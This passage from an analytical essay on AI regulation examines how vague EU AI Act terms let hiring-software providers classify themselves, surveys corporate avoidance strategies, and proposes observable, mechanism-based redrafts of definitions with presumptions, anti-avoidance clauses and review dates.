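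The public can at least look up whether a provider has claimed an exemption, because exempt systems must be registered. The Commission proposed ending this requirement, but the European Parliament and the Council restored it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI: The Trilogue Deal Is Done* (2026), an e-alert on the amendments.

If the tool is high-risk, the provider sets the scope of the first conformity assessment by choosing which jobs it covers and which future updates it allows for. Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the purpose. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges. For a hiring tool, the provider judges first, and no notified body checks the result.

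These choices become the baseline for judging later changes. Suppose the tool overlooks 4% of forklift licences when the company first sells it, but the assessment allows any update that keeps the figure below 10%. Later updates could raise the figure to 9%, and the company could argue that it had planned for this. An inspector could still object, but would first have to show that 10% was never an appropriate limit.

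### Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity

*Working Law*, by the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), describes how such readings spread and become established. Edelman calls her theory "legal endogeneity", meaning that organisations help to produce the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The theory comes from US employment law, which Edelman described in a 1990s research proposal as "broad and ambiguous", leaving employers wide latitude to decide how to comply.

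The process goes roughly like this:

1. Lawyers and personnel managers tell employers what an unclear law seems to require.
2. Employers set up structures that show attention to the law, such as anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures, and other employers copy them.
3. Managers run these structures with management's aims in mind, so a complaint about discrimination may become a personality clash to smooth over.
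4. When someone sues, the employer points to the structures.
5. Judges take their existence as a sign that the employer didn't discriminate.

Courts eventually accept a version of compliance that employers designed. Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule*, tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something inside the organisation that they couldn't observe.

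That last finding is the most worrying for AI law. Whether a reviewer "effectively" oversees a ranking is hard to observe, and a rejected cashier has little power. The study covers American judges in the last century, and a judge who defers to a grievance procedure may still reach the right result. But it gives good reason to expect trouble wherever an inspector has to infer a fact about an organisation from its paperwork.

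In the Amsterdam case about Uber's drivers, the lower court accepted the company's account of its review, as Edelman would predict. Courts don't always defer to companies in this way, but the drivers had to appeal before anyone examined what the review involved in practice.

Lawyers in Europe are already telling companies what the AI Act seems to require, and their public advice so far is fairly strict. Addleshaw Goddard says the Article 6(3) exemptions need to be read narrowly, and Freshfields warns that splitting a system into parts won't keep it out of the high-risk category. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) also covers how the draft guidelines treat human oversight and interconnected systems. Lawyers may interpret the Act more loosely when they privately advise a client with a borderline product.

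### Ways around the AI Act

Edelman's employers didn't need to intend any of this, but Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian study deliberate strategies, which they call "avoision", a blend of lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They list only strategies that comply with the letter of the Act, work against its intent and save the company money. The savings could be large. They cite estimates that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs.

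They sort the strategies by what the company is trying to get out of:

| Target | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Act | Adding a person who takes the AI's advice, so that the product arguably isn't autonomous | The Commission excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control |
| The Act's duties, through an exemption | Releasing software as "open source" while withholding what others need to use it | The open-source exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems |
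| A heavier category | Selling a tool for schools as general-purpose AI | Under the draft guidelines, a product presented as useful for everything can be high-risk |

Another strategy, nicknamed "reverse AI washing", is to put ordinary software on top of an AI model and call the result ordinary software. A vendor who sold only the points table from a fitted regression model would be doing something similar.

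The strategy most relevant to the supermarket chain is to prompt a model instead of retraining it. Suppose the chain wants the tool to favour people with unbroken careers. It could fine-tune the model on its past hiring decisions, or add one sentence to the standing instructions: "Treat gaps in employment as a sign of low commitment." Either change might remove the same 30 women from the shortlist. But Yew and colleagues expect that a deployer who only changed the prompt could more easily argue that this wasn't a substantial modification, and so avoid becoming the provider.

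The argument is weak as a reading of the law, because the definition in Article 3(23) doesn't mention training, and Schnurr includes revised system prompts among the changes that could alter a system's risks. The deployer's position is better in practice. Retraining leaves a dataset, a computing bill and a new parameter file, while someone can edit a prompt in seconds and restore it before an inspection. If the software doesn't log changes to its instructions, the deployer may win because nobody can prove that the prompt was changed.

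Most of this is still hypothetical. Yew and colleagues rely largely on analogies from other industries, and they acknowledge that courts haven't interpreted the Act and may make some strategies implausible. They wrote in 2025, before the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The draft would block several of the strategies and has a section on protecting the exemption against circumvention. But it isn't binding, and there are still no guidelines on substantial modification, where the prompting strategy would matter.

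### Why lawmakers might want open terms

The phrase "evaluate candidates" covers both software that scores job applicants and an agent that scores no one but books interviews with the applicants it prefers. Defining a high-risk hiring tool as "software that gives applicants a score" would be easy for inspectors to apply, but it would miss the agent. Schnurr wants guidance on modifications to stay flexible because rigid criteria may quickly become outdated as the technology changes. A strict definition could also discourage companies from fixing their products if every improvement meant a new round of compliance.

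It also makes sense for the company to classify its product first, because it knows what data it used, what its tests found and which features it plans to add. An authority that had to classify every product before its sale would need a very large staff, and would still have to start by asking the company for this information. *Null Compliance*, the study of New York's hiring law, notes that regulators commonly let companies determine whether and how a rule applies to them.

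Companies can also design around clear rules. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler designed a small 2001 car to count as a "light truck", a category with less burdensome environmental rules than passenger cars. They also expect developers to build models that stay just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, for instance by using a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as good. A company that does this has complied, however dangerous the smaller model may be, unless the authority can rely on some other test.

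People can exploit open terms too. Another of their examples is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for "scientific research". In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme wasn't for the purposes of scientific research. The court could do this because the term was open, whereas a court couldn't rule that a vehicle built to the exact specifications of a light truck is really a car. The drawback is the delay, as the ruling came 27 years after Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic.

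Vagueness can also hurt companies. A company that interpreted the exemptions loosely in 2027 might have to withdraw its product in 2029 under the Commission's narrow reading. Lawmakers have already accepted one complaint of this kind. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union says the old definition of "safety component" was so unclear that it could have classed more systems as high-risk than the danger justified. As part of the remedy, the amendments let the provider determine whether safety is the purpose.

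Small companies probably suffer most from vague terms. Suppose a legal opinion on whether a tool is exempt costs €20,000. That is €40 per customer for a vendor with 500 customers and €4,000 per customer for a vendor with five. The small vendor may skip the advice and risk breaking the law, or comply with rules that don't apply to it. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form of quality management, which makes compliance cheaper but doesn't help a company find out whether it has to comply. It can at least ask the Commission's AI Act Service Desk or the national authority.

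These are good arguments against replacing every open term with a number. The argument from changing technology is the weakest, because lawmakers can also update a precise list. The European Commission has to review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones without a new law, as long as they fall within the eight areas. It can also change the conditions for exemption. Even a full amendment can be quick. The Commission proposed the 2026 changes in November 2025, and the Official Journal published them eight months later, though an approaching deadline sped up the process.

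The other arguments mostly concern how an authority might use a vague term. An authority can correct a company's interpretation, or threaten to apply a strict one, only if it sometimes examines a case.

### Five regimes compared

| Regime | Who classifies first? | Can outsiders see the decision? | Who has to prove it? | Who can challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, exempt hiring tool | The provider | Yes, but not the reasons | The provider, under the draft guidelines | The authority, and anyone can complain to it |
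| New York City's hiring law | The employer | Only if it publishes an audit or notice | The city | The city, and applicants can complain to it |
| California's inventory of state systems | The agency | Only if it reports a system | Nobody in particular | The technology department, informally |
| GDPR, "solely" automated decisions | The company | Often only after a decision goes against them | The company, in the Uber case | The person affected, in court, and data protection authorities |
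| California's rules on names for driving features | The manufacturer | Yes, in its advertising | The DMV | The DMV, before an administrative law judge |

The regulated organisation classifies first in all five regimes, so going first can't explain why only some organisations get away with a generous reading. Uber and Tesla both lost, even though the meaning of "solely" is open to argument, as is what a reasonable person would take "Autopilot" to mean. Uber's drivers could sue, and the appeal court made Uber prove that its review was real. The California DMV had to make its own case, but it could find the main evidence on Tesla's website.

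New York's employers have the facts in their own files, and the city would have to prove a violation. *Null Compliance* found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't cover its tool, and the law doesn't give applicants a right to sue over a missing audit. California's agencies had even less to fear when they reported no high-risk systems in 2024. Their list changed the following year, though the definition stayed the same.

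Five regimes are too few to prove much, and the two defeats are cases that somebody chose to bring. We don't know how many companies with a weaker reading than Uber's were never sued. But the comparison fits the narrower claim better than the idea that vague wording is enough by itself. A company's reading is most likely to survive if the evidence stays inside the company and nobody outside can force the company to justify that reading.

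### Wording or weak powers?

In New York, a company can keep this power even though the wording is fairly clear. The city's rule distinguishes a score that counts for 40% from one that counts for 30%, but applicants can't see the formula and the city seldom asks for it. Null compliance there is mainly due to applicants' lack of access and the city's lack of effort, so redrafting the percentages again wouldn't solve it.

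The CV summary tool has the opposite problem, because an inspector could have the source material, a working copy and a cooperative vendor, and still not know whether a list of facts from a CV "materially influences" a decision. More powers wouldn't help, because the inspector would already have all the facts.

Often both problems are present, and a rough calculation shows how they combine. Suppose a company has a weak claim to an exemption. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *q* the chance that an authority reviews the claim, *d* the chance that a reviewer rejects it, and *F* the fine. If the company loses, it has to comply anyway and pay the fine, so claiming the exemption has an expected cost of

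*q* × *d* × (*C* + *F*).

Vague wording lowers *d*, because a reviewer may accept a weak claim. Weak powers or too few staff lower *q*. Take the €400,000 that Yew and colleagues cite as the cost of complying, and assume a fine of €1 million:

| Expected cost of claiming | 2% of claims reviewed | 50% of claims reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Vague term (half of weak claims fail) | €14,000 | €350,000 |
| Clear term (all weak claims fail) | €28,000 | €700,000 |

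Complying costs €400,000, so the company saves money by claiming the exemption in every case except the last. If 2% of claims are reviewed, clearer wording adds only €14,000 to the expected cost of claiming the exemption, but if half are reviewed, it makes claiming the exemption more expensive than complying.

The result depends on the fine. If the fine were €10 million, reviewing half the claims would deter the company even if the term stayed vague, but reviewing 2% would not under either wording. Real companies also care about their reputation, and many want to obey the law. An honest company with a good claim may comply unnecessarily if it fears a reviewer will get the case wrong.

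But the AI Act's penalty rule makes vagueness more valuable to companies than the table suggests. Article 80 reserves the fine for providers who meant to circumvent the rules, so a company with a respectable memo explaining why its tool is exempt can expect *F* to be close to zero. The vaguer the term, the easier that memo is to write. In that case, the expected cost of claiming the exemption can't exceed €400,000 even if the authority reviews every claim, unless a late redesign or lost sales add to it. An authority with excellent powers could still make the company comply, but the company would have little financial reason to do so before an inspection.

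## Rewriting definitions around what can be observed

A mechanism-based definition depends on facts that an inspector can observe in how a system works or how people use it, such as whether recruiting software prints a score next to each applicant's name. A company whose software does this would struggle to deny it, but could credibly argue that the software doesn't "materially influence" recruiters.

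The phrase "mechanism-based definition" doesn't seem to have a settled meaning in law, but several writers propose similar ideas. In *Mind The Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare how eleven laws, guidance documents and other texts describe AI agents. They want regulators to look at what determines an agent's actions, such as its permissions and the code that runs it. Sun and colleagues separate conceptual definitions, which explain what something is, from operational ones, which people can apply in practice. They cite Tomić and Štimac, who consider the AI Act's definition of an AI system mainly conceptual and therefore not enough for effective regulation. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) recommend functional definitions, which describe what a technology does without specifying how.

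Lawmakers could define the same hiring tool in four ways:

| Basis | Possible wording | What the inspector has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "intended to evaluate candidates" | What the seller wrote and said |
| Risk | "poses a significant risk to applicants" | How likely and how serious the harm is |
| Degree | "materially influences hiring" | How much the output matters to recruiters |
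| Mechanism | "gives each applicant a score" | Whether a score appears |

Risk is the hardest of these to observe by examining a product. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that risk comes from how a system interacts with its surroundings and is not a fixed property of the system. If that is right, two inspectors could examine identical software at two supermarkets and correctly report different risks. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, suggests a way to keep risk in the law without asking inspectors to measure it. Lawmakers would decide which risks to reduce, then name the techniques, uses and abilities that cause them, such as facial recognition or the ability to move physical objects.

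Lawmakers can also base a definition on the wrong feature. Osmond and Jego criticise the EU's data protection supervisor for reserving the term "agentic AI" for systems that coordinate several agents. Two inspectors could easily agree on the number of agents, but a single agent that can change a live database may do far more damage than five models that only send each other messages.

The four redrafts below are illustrations. No legislature has proposed them, and the numbers in them are invented.

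### High-risk

> *Illustration:* Software is high-risk if it scores, ranks or filters named individuals and an organisation uses it in a field on the high-risk list.

The word "software" replaces "AI system", so the inspector no longer has to find out whether a person or a program chose the weights in a points table. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026), a handbook of legal definitions of AI, ends with a chapter on when not to define AI at all. According to the handbook, companion terms such as "high-risk system" and "consequential decision" often determine what these laws cover, and in some cases may be sufficient without a definition of AI.

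An inspector applying the redraft would ask for a working copy of the system, run 50 invented CVs through it and read the rule that sorts the results. A customer's contract or settings would show that the customer uses the system for recruitment. Before the first sale there are no customers, so the provider would have to go by whom it plans to sell to, and the definition would again depend on purpose.

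The redraft would wrongly catch a filter that removes applicants under 18 from a job that the law closes to minors. It would wrongly miss software that decides who sees a job advertisement, because those people aren't named individuals yet. (The AI Act's list includes targeted job advertising.)

The easiest way for the vendor to avoid the definition is to replace each name on the screen with "Applicant 114", which takes about a minute, and claim that the software no longer ranks named individuals. Lawmakers could prevent this by replacing "named" with "identifiable", a term that data protection law already defines. The vendor could then add one line to the language model's instructions, telling it to write a glowing or lukewarm paragraph about each applicant instead of giving a score.

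### Autonomous

> *Illustration:* A system is autonomous for a listed action if it can complete that action before a person has confirmed it.

The list for recruitment might include rejecting an applicant, making an offer and deleting an application. The redraft follows Osmond and Jego, who describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between what the model writes and what the surrounding software does. They describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, a program carries it out as a command, and the result goes back to the model, until some condition ends the loop. An inspector would look for the point in the loop where the program waits for a person to confirm.

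They call the idea of "levels" of autonomy a fallacy, which goes too far. An agent that can send invitations but not rejections is less autonomous than one that can send both, and the vehicle levels show that a scale can be useful. Their proposed definition of an agentic system also includes a matter of degree, "minimal human intervention". Still, two inspectors are more likely to agree on which actions need confirmation than on an overall level of autonomy.

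The evidence would be the permission settings, the logged times of each confirmation and action, and a test in which nobody clicks "approve". Permissions are better evidence than the agent's written instructions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction to ask first, but it can't send email through an account it can't access.

The definition would wrongly cover an online form that automatically rejects applications after the closing date. If closing a vacancy isn't on the list, it would also miss an agent that closes a vacancy after 50 applications, even though later applicants would lose their chance. The easiest way to avoid the definition is to add an "approve all" button, which lets a recruiter confirm 400 rejections with one click. Lawmakers could require a separate confirmation for each person, but that wouldn't make the recruiter read the files.

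### Human oversight

For example, a standard could define a system as under human oversight if reviewers can reverse each output before it takes effect and they catch at least 35 of 50 planted errors.

The AI Act sets no pass mark for the planted-error test, and this redraft sets one at 70%. That figure is arbitrary, and some reviewers would still pass or fail by luck. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of such errors would fail about 3% of the time, and one who normally catches 60% would pass about 10% of the time. But two inspectors with the same test results would reach the same conclusion.

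The inspector would request the test files, the reviewers' decisions and a demonstration that a reversal changes what happens to the applicant. The list of who reviewed applications in an ordinary month also matters, because a company may behave differently during a test. Yew and colleagues recall that Volkswagen installed "defeat devices" that reduced emissions during testing. A supermarket chain could do something similar at almost no cost by giving its most careful recruiter the review job during the test.

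A shop owner who gets 80 applications a year and reads each one properly might wrongly fail. Fifty planted errors would make up more than a third of the files, so the owner would notice them or run out of time. A chain whose reviewers catch every overlooked forklift licence would pass even if they accepted a tool that marks down everyone from one neighbourhood.

### Substantial modification

> *Illustration:* A change is a substantial modification if it replaces the underlying model, adds a tool or a new type of input data, or alters the standing instructions. A change is also substantial if any measure fixed at the first assessment worsens from its original value by more than a stated margin.

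Schnurr suggests that guidelines could sort changes by whether they occur in the model, the rest of the system, the safeguards or the organisation. Schnurr would also include examples of changes that do and don't count, and numerical thresholds where feasible. The one-third rule for general-purpose models measures the compute used for a modification, while the margin in this redraft measures the modification's result.

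The evidence would be digital fingerprints of the model, copies of the instructions, and the results of running the same 500 applications through the old and new versions.

The redraft would wrongly count correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions as a substantial modification. It would miss an update that harmed applicants with foreign diplomas if nobody had chosen a measure for them beforehand. It might also miss changes in an agent that saves notes on each recruiter's preferences and reads them back later, because the agent's rankings could change a great deal without a new model, tool or instruction.

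People would say this agent "learns". Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, want governance documents to replace such psychological terms with descriptions of what the software does. That would help here, because "someone changed the parameters" and "the agent saved a note" describe different events that leave different evidence. Lawmakers could then add saved notes to the list of components.

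A vendor could get around such a definition most easily by choosing a measure that rarely changes. It could also add the 500 test applications to its training data, which would keep the results high whatever happened to real applicants. An authority could make both tactics harder by choosing the measures itself and keeping a second set of applications secret.

### What changes for three systems

We assume that the ranking tool's score counts for 30% of the employer's decision in New York and that the reviewer caught 12 of 50 planted errors. We also assume that the retrained model's vendor planned each retraining and set a margin of 0.05 for the impact ratio.

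| System | Question | Current wording | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | Is it high-risk? | EU: yes, under the draft guidelines | Yes |
| Ranking tool | Does New York's audit law apply? | No | Yes, if the city used the high-risk redraft |
| Ranking tool | Is there human oversight? | The AI Act gives no figure | No |
| Parole score | Is it high-risk? | The agency's answer changed between 2024 and 2025 | Yes |
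| Retrained model | Is it substantially modified? | Probably not, if the results stay within the plan | Yes, after the third retraining |

Under the rewritten definitions, the ranking tool stays in the same class in the EU, but the inspector can determine that class by looking at the screen. The result changes in New York, because an employer could no longer avoid the law by giving the score less weight.

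Under the redraft, California's corrections department could have classified its parole score from one printout, if the list included criminal justice. The redraft would also help in the EU, where it is unclear whether a points table fitted to old arrest records counts as AI.

The redraft of "autonomous" works less well for parole. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from community re-entry programmes. If an official has to sign each exclusion, the software doesn't count as autonomous for that action, even if department policy never allows the official to refuse. An auditor applying the redraft of "human oversight" would find this problem, because the official can't reverse the output.

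The retrained tool's impact ratio for women starts at 0.94 and falls by 0.02 with each retraining. After the third, it has fallen by 0.06, which is outside the margin. Under the redraft, it doesn't matter whether the vendor planned the retraining, so a permissive plan no longer exempts the tool. A retraining that raised the ratio wouldn't meet the new definition.

The redraft also gives a clearer answer for the tool that summarises CVs. The tool isn't high-risk, because it doesn't score, rank or filter anyone. That is arguably the wrong answer, since the tool calls one applicant "reliable" and another "out of work since 2024". If so, the redraft would help inspectors agree but leave applicants worse off.

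### Gaming and obsolescence

Companies will design around features that the law names. Yew and colleagues describe how, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes the general pattern, in which a rule uses a proxy for what lawmakers care about and the proxy fails because of careless drafting or new technology.

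Companies can also evade definitions based on purpose, usually more easily, because they only have to rewrite a brochure. To evade a definition based on mechanism, a company usually has to change the product, and sometimes that change is what lawmakers wanted. For example, if a vendor lists applicants by date instead of ranking them, a score no longer affects their chances, but they gain nothing if it replaces their names with numbers. Before adopting a definition, lawmakers could therefore ask whether they would be satisfied if every company took the easiest way around it.

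The features may also go out of date. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies repeatedly provoke fear and then legislation, which replaces long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules".

EU telecoms law is a good test because one of its definitions lasted while another had to be rewritten. As Meyers and colleagues recount, a 2002 directive defined a communications network roughly as whatever lets people convey signals by electromagnetic means, which has covered many new technologies. The same directive defined a communications *service* as one consisting wholly or mainly in "the conveyance of signals". Though it sounds neutral, this definition fit ordinary phone companies better than internet calling services such as Skype, which ran on other firms' networks. Many of these services fell outside the definition, although customers used them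 for the same thing. Phone companies complained about the unequal treatment until the EU rewrote the definition in its 2018 telecoms code.

Definitions of AI have also become outdated at different rates. Adams and colleagues note that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, updated its definition after ChatGPT's release to make sure it covered generative AI. The definition of an "automated decision system" in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill from 2019, needed no update because it doesn't depend on the type of technology.

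Definitions based on what happens to a person should therefore stay useful longer than definitions based on the technology. Employers were scoring and rejecting applicants before computers existed, and will presumably still be doing so in 2040. Training compute is much less durable. Meyers and colleagues expect it to become a poor proxy for a model's risk, partly because developers can now get similar abilities from smaller models. By this standard, the redraft of "substantial modification" will become outdated soonest, since it names models, tools and standing instructions.

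### Technological neutrality

EU lawmakers generally try to keep laws technologically neutral, and a definition based on mechanisms sounds like a breach of that principle. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulators target use cases and impact instead of technical details. Whether the redrafts conflict with this depends on what "neutral" means, and Meyers and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

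- The law treats technologies that do the same job in the same way.
- The law can survive technological change without constant amendment.
- The law doesn't steer innovation towards one technology.

The redraft of "high-risk" meets the first criterion fairly well. It treats a points table, a regression and a language model alike if each produces a score, which the AI Act may not do. But it treats a score differently from an unenthusiastic paragraph about an applicant, although either can keep someone from getting an interview. This difference also makes the redraft weaker on the third criterion, because vendors would have a reason to build tools that produce prose instead of scores.

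Technology-neutral wording can also become outdated. Lawmakers originally built the AI Act around systems and their uses, regardless of technique, but had to add separate rules for general-purpose models when these became prominent during the negotiations.

Meyers and colleagues accept that lawmakers sometimes have to weigh neutrality against the need for rules that are specific enough to resist gaming and practical to administer. They also note that small firms may find general rules harder to apply. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that gave their project support or input.) A reasonable compromise would be to describe outputs and actions in neutral terms and name technical components only where an inspector needs them to detect a change.

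### Presumptions that a firm can rebut

The most predictable problem with these redrafts is that they cover too much. "Software that ranks named individuals", for example, includes a spreadsheet in which a head teacher sorts job applicants by exam mark. Lawmakers could turn the definition into a presumption instead of adding exceptions until it is vague again. The spreadsheet would then count as high-risk unless its owner showed that it shouldn't.

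The EU's Digital Markets Act works this way. It presumes that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and customers if it passes set thresholds for users and for turnover or market value. The company can argue that its case is exceptional. In September 2023 the European Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, which met the thresholds. The Commission rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and ByteDance lost its challenge in the EU's General Court in 2024.

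The AI Act's exemption for listed systems looks similar, but the provider is the first to judge its own argument for exemption. US federal agencies do the same for AI uses presumed to be high-impact. A presumption works much better if someone else must accept the rebuttal before the duties stop applying.

Reviewing these rebuttals takes staff, though perhaps not many. If 2,000 products on the market score or rank people and one in ten providers files a rebuttal, the authority gets 200 rebuttals. At ten hours each, that is 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job.

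The authority would still need judgement to decide which rebuttals to accept. Lawmakers could settle the easy cases in advance, for example by accepting any software that sorts applicants by a single fact that they supplied and the recruiter chose. This would cover the head teacher's spreadsheet. For other products, the authority would have to decide whether the ranking could do real harm, which is close to the question the redraft was meant to avoid. But it would have to do this for fewer products, and it would already have the provider's evidence.

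### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause for the four redrafts could let the authority ignore a change to a system if the company made it mainly to escape a definition and people are treated much as before. This would deal with the "Applicant 114" trick without requiring lawmakers to foresee it.

The Digital Markets Act has a narrower clause, which forbids companies from splitting up a service to stay below its thresholds. The AI Act mentions circumvention in Recital 22, which explains why the Act covers some systems whose providers are outside the EU. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might still try to escape the Act by running the software abroad, showing the results to an employee there, and arguing that only the employee's decision reached the EU. They recommend that lawmakers clarify that adding a layer of people or ordinary software doesn't take a product out of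 the Act's scope.

An inspector can observe whether the change affected applicants, which is half of such a clause. If the old and new versions process the same 500 applications and their 100-person shortlists share 96 names, the change made little difference to applicants. The word "mainly" is harder to check because it concerns motive. A vendor might replace scores with paragraphs because recruiters were treating 71 and 72 as meaningfully different, and an inspector couldn't distinguish this from avoidance by looking from outside.

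One solution is for the authority to reclassify the product on the test results alone, but impose a fine only if it also has evidence of motive, such as an email. An honest vendor would have to comply but wouldn't be punished. This would create some uncertainty for everyone, since a company could keep its product outside the exact words of a definition and the authority could still apply it.

### Review dates

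A definition needs a date when lawmakers must review it, and the authority needs a way to tell if the definition is failing before then. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that metrics degrade when people optimise for them, so oversight systems should be able to detect when their own instruments are becoming less accurate.

For the margin of 0.05, the authority could do this by collecting the results of every retraining. Suppose 60 vendors report a decline between 0.04 and 0.05, and only four report one between 0.05 and 0.06. Such a sharp drop in the number of vendors just past the margin would suggest that vendors are adjusting their tools or tests to stay within it. The authority could then bring the review forward or change the test applications.

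Lawmakers would still have to decide what to change, and companies would lobby them, as employers and vendors did while New York City was revising its hiring rule. A review date may therefore not help applicants, but without one, a definition that no longer works could stay in force for years.

### Why precision isn't enough

New York's weighting rule is already exact, but it turns on a formula that normally only the employer sees.

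Schuett lists precision and practicability as separate requirements for legal definitions. A definition is precise if a case clearly does or doesn't fall under it, and practicable if people can find this out with little effort from information they typically have. New York's rule is precise for everyone, but practicable only for the employer and for an inspector who demands the formula.

The redrafts would have the same weakness if lawmakers changed nothing else. A rejected applicant can't see the recruiter's screen any more than the formula. Each redraft therefore needs a matching duty that brings the relevant fact into the open or at least preserves it:

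| Redraft | Who holds the key fact | Matching duty |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | The employer and the vendor | Tell applicants that software scored or ranked them |
| Autonomous | The employer | Log who confirmed each listed action, and when |
| Human oversight | The employer | Let the authority plant errors without warning the reviewers |
| Substantial modification | The vendor | Keep the version that was first assessed, with its instructions and test results |

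The duty to tell applicants is probably the easiest of these to meet. A rejection email could include the line "Software ranked your application". An applicant who received it could complain to the authority without having to guess whether the employer had used software. An employer who left the line out would risk a single recruiter revealing the software by describing what was on the screen.
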